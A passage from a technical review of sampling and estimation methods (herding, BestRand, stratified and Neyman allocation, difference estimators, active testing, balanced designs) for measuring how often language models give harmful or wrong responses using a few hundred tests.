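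Huang and colleagues chose the items that most reduced the posterior variance. They also applied the same estimators to randomly drawn items, which separates the benefit of choosing items from the benefit of using earlier models' results. The table gives the average absolute errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percentage points. The last column averages over all nine datasets, including those on mathematics, reasoning and law.

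| Estimator | Items | DICES | DIVE | Jigsaw | ToxicChat | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Random | 10.0 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Raw embeddings | Random | 10.5 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| Raw embeddings | Chosen | 17.8 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| Score features | Random | 6.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Score features | Chosen | 6.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

With score features, the average error over the nine datasets fell from 6.7 points to 1.5. Most of that reduction came from the estimator, which had an error of 2.7 points on random items, and choosing the items accounted for about a fifth. With raw embeddings, the estimator did worse than a plain average of random verdicts on both random and chosen items, and its error was larger on the chosen ones.

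Each figure for chosen items comes from a single run, since the selection rule is deterministic, while the figures for random items are averages over five draws. With so few items, either kind of figure can be off by several points. One variant, which used raw embeddings and no earlier results for the dataset, had an error of 0.3 points on ToxicChat, compared with 12.5 in the table. Having less information is unlikely to have caused that improvement.

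Averaging over all 16 models gives a steadier picture. Two of them cannot process images, which leaves 62 combinations of model and safety dataset.

| Estimator | Average error, random items | Average error, chosen items |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.8 | – |
| Raw embeddings | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Tuned embeddings | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Score features | 4.9 | 4.0 |

The embedding methods beat the plain average here by one or two points, even with random items. As before, choosing the items instead of sampling them at random slightly increased these methods' error. With score features, choosing the items reduced the error by 0.9 points. About 70% of that reduction came from Jigsaw, where the error fell from 6.3 points to 3.8, and about a quarter came from DICES.

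Counting wins can make a selection method look better than it is. Chosen items with raw embeddings had a smaller error than random sampling in 36 of the 62 combinations, or 58%. But random sampling's figure is an average over several draws, and a few large errors pull such an average up. If errors follow a normal distribution, a single random sample will beat the average error of random samples about 58% of the time, so the embedding method won no more often than another random sample would have. Score features won in 49 of the 62, which is well above that. (The combinations are not independent, because a fixed kernel selects the same items for every model.)

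Huang and colleagues also tested four random sampling methods that give items unequal chances of being drawn, based on predictions from earlier models' results, and then reweight the verdicts to correct for the unequal chances. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, these methods had average errors of 7.1 to 8.1 points over the nine datasets, slightly worse than giving every item the same chance.

### When earlier models do most of the work

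The error of 0.2 points from 15 ToxicChat items is too small to come from the verdicts alone, because a plain average of 15 verdicts can only be a multiple of 6.7%. For several models, the score-feature estimate's error also varied by only about 0.1 points across different random sets of 15 items, so the verdicts were hardly affecting the estimate.

Judging from ProEval's tables, the variant that rounds each predicted verdict appears to have rounded every item to 0 on ToxicChat. If so, its error equals the model's failure rate, which would be 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and between 3.8% and 6.3% across all 16 models. Estimating each model's rate as the average of the other 15, without testing any items, would have given an average error of about 0.5 percentage points, about the same as the score-feature method's error with 15 chosen items.

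Williams and colleagues had also found it hard to improve on the assumption of no change, which fails when a model differs from its predecessors. On DICES, the score-feature estimate was off by 18.1 points for Claude 4.5 Opus and 18.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 13.2 and 6.0 for random sampling. For Gemma 3 27B, the score-feature estimate was off by 11.7 points whether its items were chosen or drawn at random, about twice the error of the ordinary random-sampling estimate.

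The largest failure was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For Gemma 3 12B, one of the weakest models tested, score features gave an error of 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. ProEval groups similar models to prevent such errors, and in one grouping Gemma 3 12B fell outside the main group. But grouping can identify only models that behaved unusually on other datasets, so it would miss a model that behaved normally on those and fails in a new way on the dataset being tested.

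A small error in percentage points can also be large relative to the rate of a rare failure. On SVAMP, another set of mathematics problems, Gemini 3 Flash appears to have failed on about 2.4% of items. The score-feature estimate was off by 2.3 points, which is hardly better than reporting a rate of zero. That failure rate was about the lowest in ProEval's tests, but it is higher than the rate of any behaviour Williams and colleagues tracked in ordinary use.

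Huang and colleagues report that other methods needed 8 to 65 times as many items to come within 1 point of the true rate. With score features, one or two items were often enough, but so few items can give such a precise estimate only if the starting guess is already good. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate also can't tell when the estimate is within a point of it.

The theoretical guarantee doesn't help here, because it assumes far more earlier models than tests. These experiments had at most 15 earlier models, and usually about as many tests as earlier models.

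The same framework was better at finding failures than at measuring their rate. When it used raw embeddings and 100 tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the items selected from StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions, compared with 17% of random items. On GSM8K the figures were 30% and 7%. The selection rule favored items the model was likely to fail, so the failure rate among them greatly overstates the rate in the pool. An evaluator could use such a rule to find examples of harm but would need a separate sample to estimate how common they are.

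### Random subsets of 70 benchmarks

In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared random sampling with more elaborate methods on 70 benchmarks (44 used text, 16 also used images and 10 tested agents). They gave each method the results of five earlier models and measured its errors on other models. Most of the benchmarks count wrong answers or failed tasks, so failures on them are usually much more common than harmful responses are in ordinary use.

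Two of the methods use item response theory, which comes from the design of exams. In its simplest form with two parameters per question, the probability that a model of ability θ answers question i correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))),

where bᵢ is the question's difficulty and aᵢ describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. TinyBenchmarks fits a version of this formula to earlier models' results, groups questions with similar parameters, and tests one question from each group. From the new model's answers it estimates θ, predicts the answers to the other questions, and combines these predictions with a weighted average of the observed ones. ZipBench adds artificial results built from those of the earlier models and then selects questions in a similar way. A third method, Anchor Points, groups questions on which the same models tend to succeed.

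The table gives the average errors on the text benchmarks, in percentage points, for four sizes of subset.

| Method | 2% tested | 10% tested | 20% tested | 50% tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 7.37 | 3.17 | 2.11 | 1.05 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 2.26 | 1.45 |
| ZipBench | 6.48 | 3.03 | 2.02 | 1.10 |
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 6.41 | 4.72 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0.85 |

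Random sampling was about as accurate as the two item-response methods and much more accurate than Anchor Points, whose error hardly fell as it tested more questions. Two versions of a fourth method, which learns to predict a model's full score from a subset, did worse still, with errors averaging more than 11 points. The item-response methods had very little data here. The methods that learn from earlier results improved when Ling and colleagues gave them results from hundreds of earlier models instead of five, and the best of them matched BestRand.

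Item response theory has the same problem with rare harm as score features. If no earlier model has behaved harmfully on a prompt, the fit shows only that harm is unlikely there, and cannot distinguish a prompt that would produce harm once in 100 tries from one that never would.

BestRand, which Ling and colleagues designed, changes random sampling as little as possible. To select n items, it follows four steps.

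1. Draw 4n items at random, and run five earlier models, called probes, on all of them.
2. Compute each probe's average score on these items.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of n items from the 4n, and compute each probe's average score on every subset.
4. Keep the subset whose five averages are closest to those in step 2, and test the new model on it.

The squared distance in step 4 is a squared MMD whose kernel is the inner product of two items' probe scores. BestRand therefore has the same objective as herding with a kernel built from earlier results, but it picks the best of 128 random sets instead of building one greedily.

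BestRand's errors were 10% to 19% smaller than those of random sampling, depending on the type of benchmark and the size of the subset. On text benchmarks, an evaluator could get the same improvement by testing about 35% more random items. To select 100 items, BestRand needs 2,000 responses from probe models, and it then saves about 35 responses for each model tested. If every response costs the same, BestRand lowers the total cost only after about 57 models. That number is smaller if the probe responses cost less or already exist.

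Ling and colleagues also tested whether selection works for models unlike the earlier ones, using subsets of 20%. When the methods used results from weaker models and were tested on stronger ones, random sampling had an average error of 2.02 points, compared with 2.46 for TinyBenchmarks, 2.43 for ZipBench and 1.74 for BestRand. The order was similar when the earlier models were older than the tested ones or came from different families. Every method that had learned patterns from earlier results did worse than random sampling in these tests. BestRand may have done better because it uses those results only to choose among random subsets and estimates the rate with a plain average of the new model's results.

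When an evaluator tests several models on the same random sample, a sample with too many easy questions makes all the models look better than they are, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Ling and colleagues show that if every pair of models has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the error they share approaches √ρ times a single model's standard error as the number of models grows. With ρ = 0.5, the shared error is 71% of a single model's standard error, and testing more models on the same sample does not remove it. Drawing a fresh sample for each model avoids this shared error, but differences between the samples then add noise to the comparison.

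### Selecting by text alone

A new pool of prompts has no earlier results, so the evaluator has to choose prompts by their text. *CoT-Core* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, with 100 models held out for testing. One method, k-means, sorts the questions into as many clusters as there are tests and picks the question nearest the centre of each cluster. Another, k-center, spreads its picks as widely as possible, so that no question is far from a tested one. Pan and colleagues also had a smaller model, Phi-4, work through every question, then embedded each question together with Phi-4's reasoning and applied k-means to the embeddings.

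The table gives the average errors on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, in percentage points.

| Method | 1% tested | 5% tested | 10% tested | 20% tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3.30 | 1.49 | 1.02 | 0.63 |
| k-means on questions | 2.98 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 2.52 |
| k-center on questions | 4.77 | 5.30 | 3.93 | 3.17 |
| k-means on questions and reasoning | 3.24 | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

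When k-center picked 20% of the questions, about 2,800, its error was five times that of random sampling. Testing more questions hardly helped, which suggests that the picks were systematically unrepresentative. K-center spreads its picks widely, which overrepresents unusual questions. Herding is less prone to this fault because it picks more questions from dense clusters. But k-means, like herding, is meant to represent the whole set, and its error on MMLU rose when the sample grew from 10% to 20% of the questions.

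Results on the other benchmarks were closer. Across the 19 combinations of benchmark and budget that Pan and colleagues report, k-means on question text had a smaller error than random sampling in 10, and k-center did in 4. Adding Phi-4's reasoning raised the k-means count to 15, but the gains were modest and Phi-4 had to answer every question in the pool. It is less clear whether the approach would work for harm. Two mathematics problems that need the same reasoning are probably about equally hard, but a model's reasoning about a dangerous request may be a short refusal that looks much the same for every request.

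Huang and colleagues tried something similar for Gemini 2.5 Flash by adding the model's own reasoning to the embeddings. The best version cut the error on ToxicChat from 12.5 points to 0.1, but left the error on DICES at about 18 points. It also requires running the model under test on the whole pool, so it can reduce only the amount of judging.

Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, report the best results for embeddings. They selected between 70 and 200 prompts from a pool of about 61,500 that combined 35 recent benchmarks, and tested the selections on 18 leading models. Their method, facility location, picks a set A that maximises

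Σᵢ max w(i, j), where the sum runs over every prompt i in the pool and the maximum over the prompts j in A.

w(i, j) is the similarity of two prompts, and each prompt in the pool counts as represented by the most similar prompt in the set. Negative similarities count as zero, and the method keeps only the largest similarities for each prompt, because otherwise the first few picks would seem to represent nearly the whole pool. Facility location preserved the models' scores better than 12 other methods, some of which ranked prompts by earlier results while others selected for variety.

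Ling and colleagues also tested facility location, along with three other methods that use only the text. On 12 text benchmarks, these methods often had substantially larger errors than random sampling. The two studies used the method for different tasks. Yao and colleagues selected from 35 benchmarks at once and weighted them equally in the overall score. With 70 to 200 prompts, success depended largely on covering all 35, and they found that ranking prompts by earlier results tended to concentrate the picks in one benchmark. Embeddings easily separate coding tasks from medical questions, but selecting within a single benchmark requires separating easy questions from hard ones, which is more difficult.

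Yao and colleagues embedded each benchmark's prompts together with its reference answers, test code or expected actions, and used 12 models' results to decide how many similarities to keep. A set of harmful requests usually has no reference answers.

This suggests that safety evaluators can use embeddings to separate broad kinds of request, such as medical questions and requests for malware, but that embeddings are likely to help less within each kind. Random sampling can also cover the broad kinds if the evaluator draws a fixed number of prompts from each.

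### The evidence on harm

The table sets the five studies side by side.

| Study | Basis for selection | Budget | Failures measured | Result against random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Herding on input features | Up to 100 items | Misread digits; a smooth artificial loss | Better on MNIST, worse in 30 evenly filled dimensions |
| Huang and colleagues | Embeddings | 7 to 20 items | Disagreement with human safety labels (about 5% on ToxicChat); wrong answers | Choosing items did not help on the safety datasets |
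| Huang and colleagues | Earlier models' results | 7 to 20 items | As above | Better in 49 of 62 safety comparisons, mostly because of the estimator |
| Ling and colleagues | Item response theory | 2% to 50% | Mostly wrong answers and failed tasks | About level, but worse for unfamiliar models |
| Ling and colleagues | Best of 128 random subsets | 2% to 50% | As above | Errors 10% to 19% smaller |
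| Pan and colleagues | k-means on question text | 1% to 20% | Wrong answers | Better in 10 of 19 comparisons |
| Yao and colleagues | Facility location on embeddings | 70 to 200 prompts | Wrong answers and failed tasks | Better than 12 other selection methods |

None of these studies used herding to estimate how often a language model responds harmfully. The only one that tested herding did so on classifiers, and the safety datasets in ProEval measured how well models judge other people's material. The failures were also far more common than most harm in ordinary use. If a model answers a third of the questions wrong, even a small sample contains many failures, so any tendency for similar questions to give similar results can show up. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a sample of 300 usually contains no harmful responses.

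An evaluator who already has verdicts on an earlier model's responses to a whole pool of prompts can run the missing comparison between herding and random sampling without collecting new responses. Following Xu and colleagues, the evaluator would draw many random subpools, use herding to select the same number of prompts from each, and compare the average squared error with that of random samples from the same subpools. Repeating the draw matters because a single herded set gives only one error, which may be small by luck. Testing more models on the same herded set is a weaker substitute because their errors tend to go in the same direction.

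## Attaching valid error bars with randomised designs

Herding picks the same prompts every time, so a herded set has no valid error bar unless the evaluator can bound the kernel norm. The evaluator can instead use similarity to organise the pool or to predict verdicts, and pick the individual prompts at random. A poor kernel then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Random draws within clusters

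The simplest design of this kind is stratified sampling. The evaluator uses the kernel to sort the pool into clusters, draws prompts at random within each cluster, and computes

p̂ = Σ Wₕ ȳₕ,

where Wₕ is the share of the pool in cluster h and ȳₕ is the average verdict on the nₕ prompts tested there. Over all possible draws, each ȳₕ averages to the harm rate of its cluster, so p̂ averages to p. An estimate with this property is unbiased. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that it holds for any way of dividing the pool, as long as every cluster gets at least one test. If verdicts are deterministic, the variance is

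Σ Wₕ² (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) Sₕ² / nₕ,

where Nₕ is the number of prompts in the cluster and Sₕ² is the variance of their verdicts. Differences between clusters do not appear in this formula, so they add nothing to the error.

In the eight-prompt pool, the evaluator would draw two prompts from cluster A and one each from B and C. If both prompts in B are harmful, the estimate is always 25%. If one prompt in B and one in C are harmful, the estimate is 0%, 25% or 50%, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its standard deviation is then 0.177, compared with 0.164 for a simple random sample of four, so the misleading clusters make the estimate slightly less precise. But the estimate still averages 25%, whereas herding gives 50% every time if the harmful prompts are B1 and C1. Over all 28 ways to place two harmful prompts, the two random designs have the same average variance.

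To calculate a standard error from the results, the evaluator needs at least two tested prompts in every cluster. With 300 tests allocated in proportion to cluster size, each cluster should contain at least 1/150 of the pool.

The 3/n rule still holds under stratification if each cluster's share of the sample equals its share of the pool. The probability of seeing no harm is then at most Π(1 − pₕ)^nₕ, where pₕ is the harm rate in cluster h and nₕ is the number of samples drawn from it. Because log(1 − x) is concave, this product is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the harm rate in the whole pool. So 300 harmless verdicts still give an upper limit of 1%, even if the clustering is poor.

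The gains from proportional allocation can be small. Liu and colleagues grouped a set of academic questions by how much a smaller model's answers to them varied. Estimates from proportional draws from those groups had 91.4% of the squared error of estimates from a simple random sample, about the same improvement as testing 9% more prompts.

### Testing more where harm is likelier

An evaluator can also test some clusters more heavily than others and correct for this with the weights Wₕ. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the best allocation of n tests. If the pool is large, we can derive it in three steps.

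1. The variance is Σ aₕ/nₕ, with aₕ = Wₕ²Sₕ².
2. At the minimum, moving a small amount of testing from one cluster to another changes nothing, so aₕ/nₕ² is the same in every cluster.
3. Therefore nₕ is proportional to √aₕ = WₕSₕ.

This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives more tests to clusters that are large or have mixed verdicts.

Suppose the harm rate is 0.1%, a classifier that reads only the prompts flags 1% of the pool, and 80% of the harm comes from flagged prompts. An evaluator with 1,000 tests would allocate them as follows.

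| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pool | 1% | 99% |
| Harm rate | 8% | 0.02% |
| Wₕ × Sₕ | 0.0027 | 0.0141 |
| Prompts tested | 161 | 839 |
| Share of the estimate's variance | 16% | 84% |

The standard error falls from 0.10 percentage points for a simple random sample to 0.053. A simple random sample would need about 3,500 prompts to match that. Because 1% of the pool is flagged, the pool must contain at least 16,100 prompts to supply the 161 flagged ones.

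The standard error describes the average over many samples, and a single sample can make the estimate look more precise than it is. In this example, 84% of samples contain no harmful response to an unflagged prompt. In those samples, the evaluator would typically see 13 harmful responses among the flagged prompts, estimate a rate of 0.08% and calculate a standard error of only 0.02 percentage points.

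This matters most if the classifier misses a whole kind of harm. Suppose another 0.1% of the pool produces harm that the classifier never flags, so the true rate is 0.2%. The estimate is still unbiased, because every unflagged prompt had a known chance of selection, and its true standard error is 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for a simple random sample. But 36% of samples would contain no unflagged harm, and the usual interval would then run from about 0.04% to 0.12%, well below the true rate. Testing only the flagged prompts would be worse, because no sample could include the missed kind of harm.

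A safer interval adds the exact binomial limits for the two groups. With 13 harmful responses to 161 flagged prompts and none to 839 unflagged ones, the 95% upper limit is 0.57%, with 0.43 percentage points coming from the unflagged prompts. A simple random sample of 1,000 with one harmful response has an upper limit of 0.47%. Oversampling flagged prompts therefore nearly halves the standard error without lowering the upper limit that the evaluator can guarantee. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, this conflict arises because a bound that assumes nothing about the variances has aₕ = Wₕ², for which proportional allocation is best.

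The evaluator also has to guess the standard deviations Sₕ before testing. *TS-Neyman* (2026) estimates them from a pilot and the tests that follow. If a pilot finds no harm in a cluster, its estimated standard deviation is zero, and applying the rule literally would end testing there. Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation. Since the standard deviation of a yes-or-no verdict is at most about 0.5, no prompt is then more than about 1.7 times as likely to be tested as any other.

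### Very low failure rates

When failures are too rare for a pilot to find and no classifier exists, the evaluator can try to learn where they occur. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this for school mathematics problems. The researchers wrote templates with slots for names and numbers, and estimated how often three small models failed. Each template gave about 100,000 versions of a problem.

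Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which starts by drawing every slot's value uniformly. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in problems the model failed. After ten rounds, they mixed the learned distribution with the uniform one and drew the final sample from the mixture. They weighted each failure by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the mixture, which keeps the estimate unbiased. If a tenth of the mixture is uniform, no weight can exceed 10.

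The number of tests saved depended on how concentrated the failures were. In one template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35, and the method needed 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval. For some other combinations of model and template, it saved no tests. The factor of 156 also required taking a majority vote of 16 answers to each problem, which removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones. With a vote of four answers, the method saved almost no tests on the same template. A user who asks a dangerous question usually gets one response, so estimating harm in use is closer to the four-answer case.

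The search for failures took at least 5,000 problems, far more than a few hundred. Adapting the search to harm would also require prompts with slots, such as topic and grammatical form. Klerings and colleagues found that one grammatical form was the worst for all 16 of their models, which is some reason to expect harm to concentrate in a few slot values.

Rare harmful responses to a single prompt are a separate problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) addresses it by concentrating computation on partly written responses that seem headed for the rare outcome. The method can measure a small q(x), but it doesn't show which other prompts have a small q(x).

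### Correcting a surrogate's predictions

An evaluator can also use similarity after the draw, through a surrogate, which is any method of predicting a verdict without running the model under test. If ŷ(x) is the prediction for prompt x, the difference estimator is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ ŷ(x) over the pool + (1/n) Σ (y(x) − ŷ(x)) over a random sample.

The second term is the average residual, where a residual is the gap between verdict and prediction. Over all possible samples, this term averages to p minus the average prediction, so the predictions cancel and the estimate is unbiased. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) stresses that this is true however poor the surrogate is, provided the surrogate does not depend on the sample.

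Only the second term is random, so the estimator's variance is the variance of the residuals divided by n. A surrogate that explains half the variance in verdicts therefore doubles the effective sample size. If the other half is response noise, even perfect predictions of q(x) can't increase it further.

In the eight-prompt pool, suppose a surrogate predicts 0.8 for both prompts in B and zero for the rest. If both B prompts are harmful, the standard deviation with four random prompts falls from 0.164 to 0.033. If one prompt in B and one in C are harmful, it rises from 0.164 to 0.172. As with stratification, a wrong guess makes the estimate somewhat less precise but does not bias it.

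Survey statisticians have used this estimator since the 1970s. It is better known in machine learning from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which identifies its method for averages as the difference estimator. The surrogate can be kernel regression, an earlier model's results, or a cheap judge with human raters checking a random subset of its verdicts.

Predictions on the wrong scale can make the estimate much less accurate. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested the method on human preferences between models' responses, using 100 human labels and the raw scores of an automated evaluator. The mean squared error was 0.495, about 350 times that of the labels alone. Fitting a straight line from scores to labels beforehand reduced the error to 2% below that of the labels alone. A similar, classical fix is to multiply the predictions by a coefficient estimated from the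 sample. Survey statisticians call the result the generalised regression estimator (*PPI is the Difference Estimator*, 2026). When the predictions are useless, the coefficient is close to zero and the estimate is nearly a plain average.

An evaluator can fit the surrogate to herded prompts, but this is rarely a good use of tests. Suppose an evaluator chooses 200 prompts by herding, fits a kernel regression to the verdicts, and draws 100 more prompts at random to correct the regression's estimate. Only the 100 random prompts count towards the sample size in the standard error, so this design beats 300 random prompts only if the surrogate explains more than two-thirds of the variance in verdicts. That is impossible when half the variance is response noise, because the surrogate can explain at most the other half.

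Drawing all 300 prompts at random wastes less data, because the evaluator can use every verdict both to fit the surrogate and to correct it. The evaluator divides the prompts into five parts, predicts the verdicts in each part with a surrogate fitted to the other four, applies the difference estimator to each part and averages the five results.

### Active testing

In active testing, a surrogate also makes the evaluator more likely to draw some prompts than others. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation enough to make this practical for large models. They showed a surrogate language model a few labelled examples, had it predict the label of every item in the pool once, and never updated it. They then drew items with probabilities proportional to the loss that these predictions implied for the model under test.

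A plain average of the results would overstate the loss, since the draw favours items with high expected loss. Berrada and colleagues therefore multiply the result of the m-th draw by

vₘ = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1),

where M is the total number of draws and qₘ is the probability with which the item was drawn. With equal probabilities, qₘ = 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. When M is a small part of N, an item drawn at twice the equal probability has a weight of about 1/2, and one drawn at a fifth of it has a weight of about 5. The weighted average is unbiased.

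Across four text classification tasks, including hate speech, the method reduced squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. Sampling about 47% more items at random would give the same reduction. The loss was a continuous score based on the probability the model gave to the correct label, which carries more information than a verdict of 0 or 1.

On a set of film reviews, the method did badly with the larger surrogate because many labels were wrong. Of the 45 items with the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled. A harm judge's mistakes could have a similar effect, because a false alarm gets a large weight when the surrogate rated the prompt as safe.

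Berrada and colleagues also estimate their own error by resampling the weighted results. Intervals meant to contain the true error 95% of the time did so 88% of the time. No theorem guarantees their accuracy, because each draw depends on the earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues found that this kind of weighting did not beat random sampling when models wrote out full answers, because the weights magnified disagreements between the surrogate and the model under test. They instead sampled at random within five groups of questions, which they formed by having a smaller model answer each question ten times. Questions whose answers all agreed formed one group, and the rest were split into four equal groups by how much the answers varied. On four benchmarks, this method with approximate Neyman allocation needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same squared error. All the questions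 had answers that a program could check, and Liu and colleagues left open-ended responses to future work.

### Adaptive selection with a coverage guarantee

An interval has 95% coverage if it contains the true rate in 95% of repeated evaluations. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) choose each question based on the results so far, and their intervals' coverage still approaches 95% as the number of tests grows.

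1. Fit a vector u to each earlier model and a vector v to each question, so that a logistic function of u·v gives the probability of a correct answer.
2. For the new model, start from the average u of the earlier models and predict the result on every question.
3. Draw a question at random, favouring those whose results are uncertain or would reveal most about the new model. By default, spread 5% of the probability evenly over all questions.
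4. Record the result, update u and return to step 3 with new predictions.

If the evaluator draws question x with probability q(x) and observes the result y(x), that test contributes

(1/N) Σ ŷ + (y(x) − ŷ(x)) / (N q(x)),

where the sum covers the whole pool, and the final estimate is the average of these contributions. (Here q(x) is a chance of selection, not a harm probability.) This is the difference estimator applied to a single draw. Given all earlier results, the second term averages to p minus the average prediction, so each contribution is unbiased even though the choice of question depends on the past.

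Wu and colleagues tested this on 2,200 models, using the full results of 2,200 earlier models as history. The intervals were as narrow as those from four to five times as many random questions. Coverage was close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point even at the smallest budgets of about 240 and 300 questions. One benchmark had no history of its own, so they had to infer the question vectors from another benchmark, and the gain there was at most a factor of 1.32. They expect no gain without any relevant history.

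Their guarantee is weaker when harm is rare, because it assumes that the average of many contributions is close to normally distributed. The uniform 5% limits the weight on any one gap between result and prediction to 20. But with 300 tests, one harmful response to a prompt that the surrogate predicted to be safe could still move the estimate by 20/300, or 6.7 percentage points. A bound that holds at any sample size is possible, but Wu and colleagues calculate that a simple one for 1,200 tests would extend 1.57 on either side of the estimate, even though the true rate must lie between 0 and 1.

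### Randomised relatives of herding

Other designs make the whole sample resemble the pool, as herding does, but select prompts partly at random. The table compares these designs with stratified sampling, assuming that every prompt has the same intended chance of selection.

| Design | What chance decides | Guarantee for any pattern of harm | Patterns with a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | The prompts within each cluster | Unbiased, with a known variance formula | Outcomes are alike within clusters |
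| Cube method | A random walk towards a balanced sample | Unbiased | Harm is close to a weighted sum of the balancing variables |
| Local pivotal method | Which of two neighbours stays in | Unbiased | Neighbours have similar outcomes |
| Pairwise exchange | Which of many matched samples to test | Unbiased | The kernel norm is small |
| Kernel thinning | Which prompt of each pair stays in | Error of about 1/√n, apart from logarithms, with a modified kernel | The kernel norm is small |

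BestRand, which picks the best of 128 random subsets, offers no such guarantee, because prompts no longer have known chances of selection.

The cube method draws a random sample that matches the pool's averages on chosen variables, such as topic indicators or earlier models' verdicts. *Efficient Case-Cohort Design using Balanced Sampling* (2023) describes each possible sample as a corner of a cube with one dimension per item. A random walk starts from the vector of selection probabilities and moves only in directions that preserve the balance. If it cannot reach a corner without breaking the balance, a final step relaxes the balance slightly. The variance of the estimate is then approximately that of the residuals from a regression on the balancing variables, so balancing before the draw reduces variance in much the same way as adjusting with a linear surrogate afterwards.

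*Variance Estimation Under Local Pivotal Methods* (Greene and Dasgupta, 2026) describes the local pivotal method, in which neighbouring prompts compete for places in the sample. Each prompt starts with its selection probability, usually n/N. The method picks a prompt at random and pairs it with its nearest neighbour. If their probabilities add up to less than 1, one prompt drops out and the other takes the total. Otherwise, one enters the sample and the other keeps the remainder. Which prompt gets which outcome is random, with odds that preserve both original probabilities. In the eight-prompt pool, each prompt starts at 1/2 and is paired within its own cluster, so the sample always contains two prompts from A and one each from B and C, as in the stratified sample.

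The variance depends on how much neighbours differ, but the sample provides little information about this because neighbours rarely enter it together. In the example, B1 and B2 can never both be tested. Greene and Dasgupta propose fitting a Gaussian process to the results, using it to simulate verdicts on the untested prompts, and repeatedly drawing new samples from this artificial pool by the same method. In their simulations, this worked fairly consistently at different levels of noise. Another of their methods did well when similarity strongly predicted the response, but became less accurate as that relationship weakened.

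The method in *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (Robertson, Price and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a randomised version of herding. It starts with many random candidate samples and swaps items between pairs of them whenever this lowers the average energy distance from the pool. Energy distance is a squared MMD with a distance-based kernel. The method then picks one candidate at random. Swaps only move items between candidates, so each item's overall chance of selection never changes. If all items have the same chance of selection, the variance of the estimated rate is at most the expected squared MMD times the squared kernel norm of q.

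The improvement shrinks as dimensions are added. When 50 points were drawn from 1,000 spread evenly through a cube, the expected squared MMD was 7% of that of a simple random sample in two dimensions, 35% in ten and 44% in twenty. On measurements of metals in soil from 155 sites, the typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than with the better of the local pivotal method and a version of the cube method. The 95% intervals contained the true value between 96.1% and 97.3% of the time, although no theorem guarantees their coverage.

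Those intervals compare each tested item with its nearest tested neighbour. For verdicts of 0 or 1 and equal selection chances, the standard error simplifies to

√((1 − n/N) × d/2) / n,

where d is the number of tested prompts whose nearest tested neighbour received the other verdict. With 300 prompts from a large pool and d = 12, it is 0.82 percentage points. At a harm rate of 5%, unrelated neighbours would give a d of about 28 and a standard error of about 1.26 points, as for a simple random sample. If no response is harmful, d is zero and so is the standard error, so the evaluator needs an exact limit instead.

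Kernel thinning repeatedly halves the pool. In each round, it pairs up the prompts and randomly sends one from each pair to each half, with odds favouring the assignment that keeps the halves more alike under the kernel. In *Generalized Kernel Thinning*, Dwivedi and Mackey (2021) prove that for any fixed function in the kernel's function space, the error is very likely to be at most the function's norm times a quantity that shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, in any number of dimensions. Herding has no such general guarantee. The full algorithm also swaps prompts after the halving to reduce the MMD further. These swaps are deterministic, so an evaluator who wants every prompt to have an equal chance of selection should leave them out.

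For thinning 9,600 prompts to 300, the formula gives a 95% error limit of 0.040 times the norm of q. If two prompts have similarity 0.95 and opposite outcomes, the norm is at least 3.2 and the limit is at least about 13 percentage points. Dwivedi and Mackey also cover functions outside the kernel's space by adding a kernel under which each prompt resembles only itself, much like the mixed kernel described earlier. The error then falls nearly as fast as 1/√n for any bounded function. But for 300 prompts the guaranteed limit is 60 points, whereas the usual 95% margin for a simple random sample is at most 5.7. The actual error may be much smaller, but an evaluator could not use either limit as an error bar.

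### A procedure for a few hundred tests

The following steps use 400 tests as an example.

1. Fix the pool, its date, the test conditions, the judge and the number of tests before seeing any results. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for such estimates, warns that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance.
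2. Draw a pilot of 100 prompts at random. Run each of them twice to measure response noise, but count only the first verdict towards the harm rate.
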